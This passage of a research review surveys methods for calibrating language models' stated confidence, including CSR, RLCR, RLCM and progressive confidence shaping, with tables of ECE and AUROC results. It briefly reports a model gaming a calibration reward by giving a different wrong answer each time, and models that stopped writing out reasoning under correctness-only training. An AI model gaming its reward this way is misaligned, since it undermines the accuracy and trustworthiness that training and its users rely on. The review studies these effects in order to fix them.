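Suppose eight runs answer a question about a date. Three give the right year, three give the same wrong year, and the other two each give a different wrong year. Each run in either group of three agrees with two of the seven others. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the reward is 1.23 for a right answer, 0.57 for the repeated wrong year and 0.80 for each isolated wrong year. Training therefore favors the right answer and discourages the repeated wrong year more than the isolated ones.

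The correctness part of the reward is as necessary here as in RLCR. Without it, accuracy fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples, because a model can get the full calibration reward by giving a different wrong answer every time. Even with both parts, the final weight of 1.2 can make training discourage the right answer. If only one of eight runs is right and the wrong ones all differ, the right run gets a reward of 1 and each wrong one gets 1.2. This may be one reason the Llama model's final accuracy on HotpotQA was lower with CSR (27.0%) than with correctness-only training (30.8%).

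At test time, the model answers each question 16 times and the judge groups the answers by meaning. The confidence comes from semantic entropy, a measure of how evenly the answers spread over the groups. If all 16 agree, the confidence is 100%, and if they split evenly between two meanings, it is 50%. The results below are for HotpotQA without any paragraphs. The model has to answer from memory, so accuracy is far lower than in the RLCR paper.

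| Training of the Llama model | Source of the confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Agreement among 16 runs | 18.8% | 0.295 | 0.71 |
| Correctness only | Agreement among 16 runs | 30.8% | 0.257 | 0.81 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Stated number, one run | 25.7% | 0.176 | 0.83 |
| RLCR | Stated number, one run | 28.2% | 0.176 | 0.69 |
| CSR | Agreement among 16 runs | 27.0% | 0.098 | 0.91 |

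CSR and RLCR are hard to compare directly because CSR measures confidence by agreement among samples, while RLCR uses the number the model states. On a Qwen model, agreement among samples gave an AUROC of 0.84 before any training, higher than the 0.75 of RLCR's stated numbers. Comparing CSR with correctness-only training is fairer, since confidence is measured the same way for both, and there CSR cut ECE by more than half and raised AUROC by 0.10. Yu and colleagues also computed confidence from the samples in four other ways, and the gains held in 23 of 24 comparisons with the untrained and correctness-only models. This is good evidence that training changed the answers themselves and that the gains don't just depend on one formula.

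CSR's 16 runs contain no long reasoning, and on the Qwen model they used about a third as many tokens as RLCR's single response. Grouping the answers also takes 120 comparisons by the judge for each question. A simple measure of word overlap can replace the judge with ECE almost as good, but it ranks answers less well when they are full sentences, which can say the same thing in many ways. Yu and colleagues tested only short factual answers. Long texts or computer programs would need a different way to decide whether two responses agree.

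## Improving confidence through prompts and more thinking, without further training

Someone who uses a model through a company's interface usually can't retrain it, but they can change the text that comes before the stated confidence. They can ask the model to list reasons its answer might be wrong, let it reason for longer, let it search for evidence, or have a fresh run of the model review the reasoning.

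One team reports that reasoning models are better at expressing their confidence, while others report that more reasoning makes models overconfident. Differences in which questions each team counted and how it measured the model's confidence explain much of this apparent disagreement, but not all of it.

### Reasoning models compared with ordinary ones

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with ordinary instruction-tuned models from the same families, all with about 32 billion parameters. The models answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two test factual recall: TriviaQA (quiz questions) and NonambigQA (short questions with a single clear answer). The other four contain hard multiple-choice questions, half of them in mathematics. The prompt told every model to solve the question, assess its confidence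 step by step, and pick one of ten confidence levels, from "Almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "Almost certain" (90 to 100%).

The reasoning models were better calibrated even when they were little or no more accurate. The recall questions show this most clearly, because thinking does little to help a model remember a fact. On TriviaQA, an ordinary Qwen model and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning had almost the same accuracy (71.8% and 72.7%), but ECE was 0.129 for the ordinary model and 0.042 for the reasoning model. The ordinary model chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of the questions. In the GLM family, the reasoning model was less accurate than the ordinary one on NonambigQA (57.0% against 64.0%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

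According to the paper, the reasoning models did better on every calibration measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. The full results show one more exception, in mathematics, where the reasoning model had a slightly higher ECE. Two of the six reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode, also have identical results to three decimals on all six datasets. The paper doesn't explain this, and one set may have been copied over the other by mistake.

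Qwen3 provides the cleanest comparison because the same model can answer with or without extended thinking, so differences in training can't explain a difference in calibration. Yoon and colleagues also tested it with the ten confidence levels described only in words, which gave results that come from Qwen3 itself. On TriviaQA, thinking cut its ECE from 0.169 to 0.079 and raised its AUROC from 0.67 to 0.78, while accuracy rose from 71.7% to 74.2%.

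The format in which a model states its confidence also makes a large difference. When the researchers asked for a plain probability instead of a level, the ECE of the Qwen reasoning model on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184. On NonambigQA, the reasoning models no longer had a better ECE than the ordinary ones in three of the four families. Their AUROC was still higher in all four families on both datasets, so their advantage in ranking answers is a more robust finding than their advantage in ECE. Part of the benefit of levels may arise simply because the top one counts as about 95%, which prevents a model from claiming complete certainty. Still, offering a model a short list of labelled levels is easy and worth trying first.

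### What the trace contributes

Writing out steps is not enough to improve calibration. Yoon and colleagues cut reasoning traces off at every tenth of their length and had the model give an answer and a confidence at each cut. For reasoning models, calibration on the recall questions mostly improved steadily as the trace went on. For ordinary models, it usually showed no clear trend and sometimes got worse. On NonambigQA, the ordinary models had their best Brier scores before they had written any reasoning.

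Unlike other models, reasoning models explore. They propose an answer, try another, and go back and check. To test whether this exploration matters, the researchers had GPT-4.1 edit the Qwen reasoning model's traces, then had the Qwen model give its answer and confidence from the edited version. In one example, the question is which country's highest honour is the Order of the Elephant. In the original trace, the model suggests Denmark, considers Britain, Canada, Sweden and Norway, and repeatedly expresses uncertainty. The edited version keeps only the sentences that support Denmark.

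| Trace the model answered from | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC | NonambigQA ECE | NonambigQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.78 | 0.195 | 0.75 |
| Without the passage assessing its confidence | 0.063 | 0.76 | 0.187 | 0.72 |
| Without hedges such as "I think" | 0.109 | 0.84 | 0.262 | 0.78 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.73 | 0.341 | 0.73 |
| No trace | 0.150 | 0.69 | 0.359 | 0.62 |

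After pruning, ECE was about as bad as with no trace, although accuracy barely changed. Some of this damage probably comes from lost hedges, because pruning the Elephant trace removed those too. But the AUROC results suggest that removing hedges and removing alternatives have different effects. Without hedges, the model on TriviaQA chose almost only the 95% and 65% levels, which made it overconfident, but it still mostly gave the lower level to wrong answers. Without alternatives, it also became worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense, because a trace that argues only for Denmark gives the model little reason to doubt that answer.

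An ordinary model can pick up the same habit from examples in its prompt. Yoon and colleagues put three exploratory traces from the Qwen reasoning model into the prompts of three ordinary models, and ECE and AUROC improved for all three on both recall datasets. The paper compares these results with a two-turn prompt that often did worse than the standard one, so the gains look somewhat larger than they should. Against the better of the two prompts, ECE on TriviaQA fell from 0.129 to 0.091 for Qwen, from 0.084 to 0.029 for GLM and from 0.118 to 0.096 for EXAONE. Accuracy changed by at most about two points from the standard prompt. This method is easy to try for someone who can't train their model, though it makes the prompt and responses longer.

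If a model's stated confidence depends on what its trace contains, another model should be able to infer a similar confidence by reading the trace. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, tested this on a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. They gave only the trace to GPT-4o-mini, had it predict the final answer, and used the spread of its predictions to measure uncertainty. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this measure identified DeepSeek's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's stated confidence. When there was no trace, the two measures were only weakly related.

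Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no hidden sense of its own uncertainty to report, and that its stated confidence summarises the alternatives it wrote down. The second claim fits the pruning results well, but the first goes beyond the evidence. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.57, so they often differed on individual questions even though they were about equally good overall. With 270 questions, the margin on each AUROC is roughly 0.05. Results from probes also suggest that a model can have information about its own uncertainty that it doesn't use when it states its confidence.

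### How much thinking helps

The same experiment shows most clearly what happens when a model goes from no thinking to some. Podolak and Verma controlled the length of each reasoning trace by cutting it off at a fixed number of tokens or, if the model stopped early, adding the word "Wait" to make it continue. The questions came from five datasets of facts and mathematics.

With no thinking, accuracy was 41% and the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56, little better than chance. With 100 to 500 tokens of thinking, accuracy rose to 63% and AUROC to 0.80. On factual questions, about 220 tokens raised AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 but accuracy only from 51% to 53%, so again the confidence improved much more than the answers did. On mathematics, the model needed more thinking, about 3,500 tokens, before its stated confidence did nearly as well as semantic entropy, which the researchers computed from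 ten short answers without reasoning.

They also compared the two methods when each used around 220 tokens per question. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.72 for the stated confidence. But the sampled answers were right only 37% of the time, compared with 55% for the single answer after reasoning. A user who wants correct answers as well as warnings about likely errors may prefer the single answer.

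Despite these AUROC figures, the model was very overconfident. After thinking, it stated about 95% confidence on average when it was right and about 80% when it was wrong. Its accuracy was 63%, so its average confidence was nearly 90% and its ECE was at least about 0.26. A few hundred tokens of thinking made the stated confidence useful for deciding which answers to check first, but the percentages were too high to take literally.

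The benefit of going from some thinking to a lot is less clear. When Yoon and colleagues let their reasoning models finish normally and then added "Wait" to force further rounds, calibration didn't reliably improve. The first few hundred tokens can still help, because a model that has stopped on its own has usually considered the obvious alternatives already, while one that has barely started has not.

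In *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning effort of two commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini, between low, medium and high. Averaged over all five datasets, more effort improved both accuracy and ECE. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high effort raised accuracy by 10.8 points and lowered ECE by 5.5 points. They nevertheless summarise the result as models becoming "even more overconfident with deeper reasoning".

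More thinking can raise a model's confidence and still improve its calibration. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its expected calibration error (ECE) equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Accuracy on GPQA rose by 10.8 points, so ECE would have fallen by the same amount if confidence had not changed. It fell by only about half as much, so average confidence probably rose by around five points. Calibration improved because accuracy rose more than confidence did, so a user should not expect the same benefit where thinking doesn't improve the answers.

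The most quoted figures for harm are rises in ECE of 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. They come from a narrower analysis of only the questions each model got wrong at every level of effort. Accuracy on those questions is zero by construction, so ECE equals the average stated confidence and rises whenever that average does.

Even a perfectly calibrated model could fail this test. Suppose a model gets 60% of its questions right with little thinking and states 60% confidence every time. With more thinking, it gets 80% right and states 80%. Its ECE over all questions is zero in both cases, but on the questions it gets wrong both times, ECE rises from 0.60 to 0.80. The analysis therefore can't show that thinking makes calibration worse overall, though it does show that thinking makes o3-mini more confident in some of its wrong answers, which matters to anyone who relies on high confidence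 as a safety check.

Another result from Mei and colleagues, on SimpleQA, is stronger evidence of harm, and it counts all the questions. SimpleQA's makers chose its short factual questions because GPT-4 had got each of them wrong at least once. More effort raised accuracy only slightly but raised ECE by much more. All the models in the study got fewer than 40% of the questions right. Thinking longer usually won't give a model a fact it doesn't know, but it can give the model more reasons to believe its guess.

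This is still in tension with the gains on factual questions in the other two studies. Part of the tension comes from different starting points, since Podolak and Verma began with no thinking, while Mei and colleagues began with a low setting on models that already reason. The measure also contributes, because more thinking can raise confidence in both right and wrong answers, which increases ECE, even if confidence in the right answers rises more. Mei and colleagues don't report AUROC, so readers can't check whether this happened on SimpleQA.

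A moderate amount of exploratory thinking probably makes stated confidence better at ranking answers, including on questions of fact. Beyond that, more thinking lowers ECE mainly when it improves the answers. These text-only studies used models from 2025 or earlier, and several newer generations have since been released, so the sizes of the effects may well have changed. It therefore makes sense to run a few hundred of one's own questions at two or three effort settings before choosing one, including questions the model often gets wrong, because high accuracy hides overconfidence. For the Gemini model that Mei and colleagues tested, the correlation between accuracy and ECE across datasets was −1, as one would expect if a model states about the same confidence on every question.

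### Why token probability gets worse after reasoning

After a reasoning trace, using token probabilities instead of the model's stated confidence is usually a bad idea, even if the interface provides them. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) studied vision-language models, which answer questions about images. In one example, the correct answer was 2 inches, but the model answered 3 inches both with and without reasoning. As the trace settled on 3, the probability of that answer rose sharply and ended higher than it was without reasoning.

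As in text models, the final answer after reasoning is close to a copy of the trace's conclusion. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning raised the probability of right and wrong answers alike. To test whether copying explained this, they took 3,900 traces that mentioned the final answer, masked each mention, and recomputed the answer's probability. They scored the result with the prediction rejection ratio, which measures how well discarding the least confident answers first removes errors. Perfect ordering scores 1 and random ordering about 0. The score was 0.498 without reasoning and 0.141 after reasoning. Masking the answer raised it to 0.475, while masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. The answers were the same in all the versions with a trace, so the difference came from the probabilities alone.

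This is good evidence for the explanation on that dataset, which has short open-ended answers. In mathematics, masking random tokens did a lot of damage, presumably because each step depends on earlier ones, so the test is harder to interpret there. Trace length doesn't seem to be responsible, because longer traces went with lower confidence.

The next table shows results for Qwen3-VL models with eight billion parameters on MathVista, a set of mathematics questions with images. The first two columns of results are for the same model with different prompts, and the last is for a version trained to reason. All values except accuracy are prediction rejection ratios.

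| Source of the confidence | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer's tokens | 0.432 | 0.219 | 0.011 |
| Probability of "yes" when asked if the answer is right | 0.473 | 0.557 | 0.291 |
| Agreement among ten runs | 0.345 | 0.684 | 0.767 |
| *Accuracy of a single run* | *63.6%* | *70.4%* | *80.3%* |

Accuracy rose from left to right, while token probability became almost useless for flagging wrong answers. Agreement improved because each run writes its own trace, and comparing traces can reveal uncertainty that no single trace shows. Welch and colleagues could compare the same model with and without reasoning in 16 cases across models and datasets, and agreement had a lower ECE with reasoning in all 16. But reasoning did not always make agreement better at ranking answers. On a set of pet photographs, where reasoning hardly helps,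 the same Qwen model's prediction rejection ratio for agreement fell from 0.525 to 0.264.

Stated confidence is a different readout, so these results don't mean that reasoning damages it. The closest measure in the study is the "yes" probability in the middle row, taken when the model is given its own answer and asked whether it is right. The versions that reason do so again before replying. Reasoning improved the ECE of this probability in all eight comparisons on the two datasets that require working something out, but worsened it in all four on OK-VQA, a set of image questions that require outside knowledge. The paper doesn't discuss this pattern. Reasoning also lowered all four models' accuracy on OK-VQA, by between 3 and 11 points, while raising accuracy in six of the eight cases on the other two datasets.

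This broadly agrees with what Mei and colleagues found in text. ECE tends to improve where reasoning produces better answers and to worsen where the model lacks the necessary facts. The match isn't exact, since ECE improved in two of the eight cases although accuracy didn't. But the same general pattern appears with different models, a different kind of input and a different way of measuring confidence.

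### Asking for doubts and rereading the trace

The simplest intervention is to ask the model to consider what might be wrong with its answer before it states its confidence. For reasoning models, the benefit seems small. Three of the six models that Yoon and colleagues tested rarely assessed their confidence even when the prompt told them to, so the researchers had to add the opening of a confidence assessment to the reasoning trace and let the model continue it. Removing this passage afterwards raised the Qwen reasoning model's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.042 to 0.063 and lowered it slightly on NonambigQA. AUROC fell a little on both. The model had already considered alternatives while answering the question, so a separate passage helped less. RLCR also has the model write a similar passage, but it trains the model on the confidence that follows.

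Mei and colleagues compared four prompts on four commercial reasoning models. The simplest asked for an answer and a confidence. The others asked the model to think step by step, to give a confidence for each step, or to list its five best guesses with a confidence in each. On average, the choice of prompt made little difference to accuracy or calibration. One exception was Claude, which became less accurate and less well calibrated when asked to list five guesses.

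Prompts had more effect on ordinary models, but the effect was not always good. Yoon and colleagues had four of them list four candidate answers and keep the one they were most confident in. On TriviaQA, this raised AUROC for three of the models but raised ECE for all four. Having the models state a confidence after each of four steps lowered ECE for three of them. These results suggest testing each prompt on the model it is meant for and measuring both ECE and AUROC, because a prompt that improves one can harm the other.

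Rereading is a more thorough way of asking for doubts. Mei and colleagues gave the first run's trace to a fresh run of the same model, which stated its confidence in the original answer but was not allowed to change it. They tried three instructions:

- think about the trace and give a confidence
- find the flaws in the trace and give a confidence
- find the flaws, without seeing the confidence from the first run

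The neutral instruction slightly increased average ECE on the three hardest datasets, since it often made models more confident in their answers. Asking for flaws lowered average ECE on all three when the second run was given the earlier confidence. Without that earlier confidence, average ECE fell on two and rose slightly on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer. The largest improvements were on SimpleQA, where the models had been most overconfident.

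The averages combine opposite effects, since rereading improved calibration for DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini but worsened it for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude started as the best calibrated of the models, but after rereading, the share of its answers with 90% to 95% confidence nearly doubled. Mei and colleagues suggest that something in the way Anthropic built the model may be responsible, but they have no way to check.

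It is also unclear whether the models that improved had found real flaws. An instruction to look for flaws will tend to lower confidence in every answer, which lowers an overconfident model's ECE even if the criticism is useless. Suppose a model gets 35% of its questions right and states 90% confidence on all of them, then 60% on all of them in the second run. ECE falls from 0.55 to 0.25, but the confidence still doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The paper doesn't report AUROC before and after rereading, which would settle the question.

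Rereading also needs a second run for each question and access to the trace. Some companies don't provide a usable trace, which is why Mei and colleagues left Gemini out of this experiment. The model that rereads the trace doesn't have to be the one that wrote it. In Podolak and Verma's experiment, GPT-4o-mini did nearly as well as DeepSeek's own stated confidence, so a cheap outside model is reasonable to test.

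### Search, and confidence in scientific claims

If a model doesn't know a fact, more thinking can't supply it, but a search might. The largest reported benefit from search comes from *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). The paper also reports that long thinking budgets harm calibration, and it is often cited as evidence against reasoning for that reason, but it measures something different from calibration in the usual sense.

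The material comes from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research. The scientists who write these reports label many of their statements as low, medium, high or very high confidence, based on how much evidence there is and how far experts agree. Lacombe and colleagues removed the labels from 300 statements and had models guess them. Three people without expertise in climate science got 36.2% right, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model without search, got 48.7%.

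In this task, the model judges how confident the experts were and never states how likely its own guess is to be right. A model that picked the correct label 45% of the time could still be perfectly calibrated if it stated 45% confidence in each pick. Lacombe and colleagues use "overconfidence" to mean a tendency to choose labels that overstate the experts' confidence. This is useful to know about a model that summarises science for the public, but it can't contradict findings about a model's confidence in its own answers.

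If the task is treated as a test of judging evidence, the results on thinking are mixed. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a smaller model with an adjustable thinking budget, got 41.7% of the climate labels right with no thinking. Its accuracy rose to 45.0% with a small budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. With 300 statements, each figure has a margin of error of about five or six points, so the early peak could easily be chance, and the dip is only slightly larger than chance would explain. The shift towards higher labels looks clearer, with the model's average label going from 6% above the experts' with no thinking to 21.3% above it at 384 tokens.

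A second test used the International Agency for Research on Cancer's classifications of possible causes of cancer. Accuracy fell from 66.9% without thinking to 62.4% at the smallest thinking budget, and the excess in the average label grew from 15.6% to 35.6% at 320 tokens. So on both kinds of material, some thinking made this model treat claims as better established than the experts did. The researchers varied the thinking budget of only one model, so these results can't show whether the effect is common.

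A statement's wording also partly predicts its label. OpenAI's o3 declined to label all 300 statements directly and eventually wrote a short program that chose labels from phrases in the text, such as "high" for a sentence containing "very likely", and got 40.7% right. A small classifier with 355 million parameters, trained on the other labelled statements from the reports, got 53.7% right, more than any of the large models without search.

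With search, Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 48.7% to 89.3%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 45.0% to 88.3%. Lacombe and colleagues take this to mean that access to evidence matters more than time to think. But the models may simply have copied the confidence labels. The IPCC reports are public, and the label appears in brackets at the end of each sentence, so a search for a statement could also return its label. Lacombe and colleagues report no check for this.

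Search is still sensible for factual questions, because finding the right document can correct the answer as well as the confidence. But users can't infer from the rise to 89.3% how far to trust the confidence a model states after searching. A model that finds an unreliable page, or a page about a different person with the same name, may become surer of a wrong answer, much as it can after a long trace. Testing this would require questions with known answers, a search tool that can't reach the answer key, and the model's stated confidence in its own answers with and without search.

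## Rewarding confidence during the reasoning

Prompts and longer thinking change a model's reasoning on one question at a time, while training can change it on every question. But RLCR and similar methods score only the end of the response, so a trace that goes wrong in its first paragraph gets the same score as one that goes wrong in its last line if the answer and stated confidence are the same. Several newer methods also try to reward confidence during the reasoning.

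### How a reward can depend on an unfinished trace

An unfinished trace has no answer to mark, and paying people to grade each step is expensive. A cheaper approach is to cut the trace at some point and add the marker that ends the model's thinking, which forces the model to answer from what it has written so far. Repeating this several times from the same prefix gives a success rate, the fraction of forced answers that are correct. The only labels this requires are the reference answers that correctness-only training already uses.

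The rate is a rough estimate. With ten samples, a prefix with a true rate of 0.5 usually gets an estimate between 0.3 and 0.7. The rate also measures how likely the model is to answer correctly if it stops thinking at that point, so it can be near zero for a trace that has set up a long calculation correctly but hasn't finished it.

Although the two methods below that use forced answers take measurements in the middle of a trace, they combine the measurements from all the cuts into one number per trace. Every token shares that number as usual, so the middle gets no separate credit.

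### RLCM and the confidence margin

Wang, Zuo and colleagues call their method RLCM, for "reinforcement learning with confidence margin". It adds four steps to ordinary GRPO training.

1. A program cuts each trace at several preset lengths, and the model gives several forced answers from each prefix. The share of right ones is the prefix's success rate.
2. A probe, in this case a network with two layers, reads the model's activations at each cut and outputs a confidence between 0 and 1. The probe trains alongside the model, with the success rates as its targets.
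3. Prefixes with a success rate of at least 0.5 count as promising and the rest as unpromising. The margin is the average confidence in the promising prefixes minus the average confidence in the unpromising ones.
4. The trace earns 1 for a right final answer or −1 for a wrong one, plus the margin times a small weight, which was 0.1 in the experiments.

Suppose a trace has three cuts with success rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, and the probe's confidences are 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The first two prefixes are unpromising, with an average confidence of 0.4, and the third is promising. The margin is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3, which adds 0.03 to the reward.

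This rewards ranking and doesn't require the confidences to match the success rates. Values of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0 would give the same margin, although all three are well above the true rates. Values of 0, 0 and 1 would give the largest possible margin, although none is accurate. The margin is therefore not a proper scoring rule. The probe's own training uses log loss, which is proper, so it keeps the probe's values near the real success rates, but it changes only the probe. The margin affects the model by making some traces more likely, including those whose activations let the probe tell promising prefixes from unpromising ones.

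If all of a trace's prefixes are promising, the margin is their average confidence, and if none are, it is minus that average. Three promising prefixes with confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 have a margin of 0.7, more than twice that of the trace above. So the reward also favours traces that become promising early, and it discourages confidence in traces that never do.

The margin has the most effect on questions whose responses are all right or all wrong, which a model trained only on correctness can't learn from. The scores of these responses differ only because of the margin. Its weight is just 0.1, compared with the two-point gap between a right answer and a wrong one, but dividing by the spread of the scores turns the small differences into full-sized advantages.

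Wang, Zuo and colleagues chose a ranking reward because a Brier penalty had worked less well for them. Changing the weight of that penalty traded accuracy against ECE, and no weight consistently improved both.

### RLCM's results in mathematics

The researchers took a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model that had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and trained it further on mathematics problems. The table gives the ECE on five sets of problems, with averages in the last two columns. AMC and OlympiadBench are sets of competition problems.

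| Further training | Source of the confidence | MATH-500 | AMC | OlympiadBench | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average ECE | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Probe | 0.132 | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.101 | 54.3% |
| Correctness only | Probe | 0.203 | 0.045 | 0.096 | 0.108 | 0.195 | 0.130 | 62.1% |
| RLCR | Stated number | 0.065 | 0.111 | 0.205 | 0.243 | 0.321 | 0.189 | 61.0% |
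| RLCM | Probe | 0.133 | 0.070 | 0.068 | 0.061 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 61.8% |

The three rows with a probe are the fairest to compare. RLCM kept almost all the accuracy that correctness-only training added, and its average ECE was 0.091, compared with 0.130 for correctness-only training. But a probe on the starting model already had an ECE of 0.101. So most of RLCM's benefit was avoiding the calibration loss that came with correctness-only training, which it failed to do on AMC.

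RLCR's average ECE was about twice RLCM's, but the two used different confidence readouts. The ablation by Wang, Zuo and colleagues is a better test of the reward because it gives every variant the same probe.

On MATH-500, RLCR was better calibrated than RLCM, with an ECE of 0.065 against 0.133. RLCM's error there was all underconfidence. RLCR's was all overconfidence on all five sets, so its average confidence on each equals its accuracy plus its ECE. By that calculation, its average confidence fell from 95% on MATH-500 to 68% on AIME 2025, while its accuracy fell from 89% to 36%. Confidence dropped far less than accuracy, so the MATH-500 result alone understates how overconfident RLCR is on harder problems.

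The main results include only accuracy and calibration errors, not AUROC, which would be the natural test of a method that rewards ranking. Voting offers some indirect evidence. The researchers sampled many answers per problem and compared a simple majority vote with one that weighted each answer by its confidence. Weighting raised RLCM's average accuracy from 73.3% to 74.8%. It raised accuracy by 0.4 points after correctness-only training and lowered it by 0.8 points after RLCR. These small differences suggest that RLCM's confidence was a somewhat better guide to which answers to trust than the other two methods' confidence.

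RLCM also had the lowest ECE at nearly every point where the researchers cut the traces. This is useful for stopping the model as soon as its confidence is high enough. On AMC, confidence-based early stopping reached similar target accuracies with far fewer tokens after RLCM than after correctness-only training. RLCR was harder to use for this because its stated confidence moved in coarse steps, so small changes to the stopping threshold often had no effect.

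The wording of the traces differed too. On AIME 2025, correctness-only training made self-corrections such as "wait" much rarer, while RLCM left them about as common as before. The reward doesn't depend on wording, so this was a side effect. The difference may help explain RLCM's better calibration, since Yoon and colleagues found that a model's confidence became less reliable when they removed alternatives and backtracking from its traces.

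### Premature confidence and how to measure it

A model can settle on an answer before it writes the reasoning meant to support it. In *Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning*, Gai, Zeng and colleagues (2026) measure this by forcing the model to answer at eleven points, from 0% to 100% of the way through its reasoning, and recording how often the answers at each point match its final answer, whether or not that answer is right. In one of their examples, agreement rises from 12% to 99% over the course of the reasoning. If agreement is high from the start, the reasoning that follows can't have done much to determine the answer.

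Traces are classified by the rank correlation between agreement and position. The correlation is 1 if agreement rises at every cut and near 0 if agreement has no trend, and anything below 0.4 counts as premature confidence. The measure is crude because it ignores the level of agreement. A trace in which agreement rises steadily from 92% to 100% counts as progressive, while one in which it fluctuates around 30% counts as prematurely confident.

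The researchers then had o3-mini check traces by two 32-billion-parameter models for logical flaws. Premature confidence was strongly linked to flaws on CSQA, a set of commonsense questions, where prematurely confident traces averaged 0.47 flaws and the others 0.17. The link was moderate on law-school admission questions, where the averages were 5.84 and 4.36, and weak on graduate-level science questions and a set of multi-step puzzles, where the difference was only about a tenth.

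Wrong answers don't fully explain the link. Among right answers on CSQA, with a slightly higher cut-off, 12.5% of the prematurely confident traces had a flaw, compared with 3.7% of the others. But one of the paper's own examples suggests that the automatic checker may not always be reliable. In that example, James thinks of criminal justice as a computer program, and the model has to choose the idea he might not like. The model answered "manual", and at every cut at least 92% of the forced answers agreed. Gai and colleagues treat the trace as self-contradictory because it includes a remark that James would probably favour a different option, "control model". But the task was to choose something James would dislike, so that remark seems a good reason to reject "control model". The pattern held when DeepSeek-R1 did the checking, although two checkers can make the same mistake.

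Rewarding a model only for correct answers can encourage premature confidence. Gai and colleagues studied this with Countdown, a puzzle in which the model uses arithmetic to combine given numbers into a target. For example, it can make 936 from 467, 55 and 524 as (467 + 524) − 55. During training, some versions of a three-billion-parameter Qwen model stopped writing out their reasoning and gave only the final equation. When the researchers asked one of these versions to explain its thinking, it solved 59 of 100 puzzles, and its explanations contained 169 flaws. A version that had kept writing out its reasoning solved 98, with two flaws.

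This habit grew stronger on the hardest puzzles, even though guessing early rarely works on them. According to Gai and colleagues, the model seldom wrote a trace that built up to a right answer on such puzzles, so the reward had little good reasoning to reinforce. Among Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the larger ones were more often prematurely confident on chemistry questions, even before any reinforcement learning.

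### Training against early commitment

To discourage this, Gai and colleagues developed progressive confidence shaping. The method cuts the trace at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, and forces the model to answer ten times at each cut. In training, they check these answers against the correct answer instead of the model's final answer, partly so they can reuse the existing checker. Their "confidence" during training is therefore the same kind of success rate as in RLCM.

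The six success rates $c_k$ get fixed weights $w_k$ of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 and −0.5. The weighted sum is a penalty, which the algorithm subtracts from the advantage $A$ of every token in the trace:

$$\tilde A = A - \eta \sum_k w_k\, c_k$$

Here $\eta$ sets the strength of the shaping. With $\eta = 1$, some typical traces come out as follows.

| Trace | Success rates at the six cuts | Change in advantage |
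|---|---|---|
| Improves steadily | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | +0.70 |
| Finds the answer suddenly halfway | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | +0.90 |
| Right from the start | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 |
| Wrong from start to finish | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Abandons a right answer halfway | 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 | −0.90 |

The method only loosely penalises early commitment. A trace that has the right answer from the start isn't penalised but misses the bonus for improving. A trace that starts with a wrong answer and keeps it gets no extra penalty either, although this is the most harmful kind of premature confidence. The formula also doesn't favour gradual change, since a sudden discovery earns a larger reward than steady progress.

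RLCM treats early success differently. A trace gets the largest possible margin if all its prefixes are promising and the probe assigns high confidence to each one. This makes more sense for calibration, because early confidence is appropriate on an easy question. The argument for shaping is that it might produce better reasoning on hard questions.

The accuracy gains were largest on the harder of two versions of Countdown, where the three-billion-parameter model scored 19.1% with correctness-only training and 61.1% with shaping. The share of traces with at least one flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. On the easier version, accuracy rose only from 79.2% to 81.4%.

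Discouraging early answers accounts for only part of the 42-point gain on the harder version. Shaping also gives a bonus to wrong traces that came close to the right answer late on, so the model can learn even from puzzles it never solves. When the researchers applied shaping only to traces with right final answers, the gain shrank to 24 points. The correctness-only baseline also seems to have got stuck. Even with 128 attempts per puzzle it solved 24.0%, hardly more than with one attempt, while the shaped model solved 81.2%. The gain might have been smaller against a better baseline.

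Gains in other areas were smaller. On multiple-choice science questions, accuracy rose by 2.9 to 5.8 points for the three Qwen3 models. A seven-billion-parameter model improved from 32.2% to 35.1% on a set of hard mathematics problems. With 64 attempts per problem, a smaller model solved two more of the 30 problems in each of two competitions, AIME 2025 and HMMT 2025, a gain of 6.7 percentage points.

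These results don't show that the final answers became better calibrated. Gai and colleagues report accuracy, flaws and how success rates change along the trace, but their main results include no ECE, Brier score or AUROC for final answers. There is also little reason to expect better calibration from the reward, since it has no term for the confidence a model expresses in a wrong final answer. Someone who needs calibrated confidence would have to add another method and measure the result.

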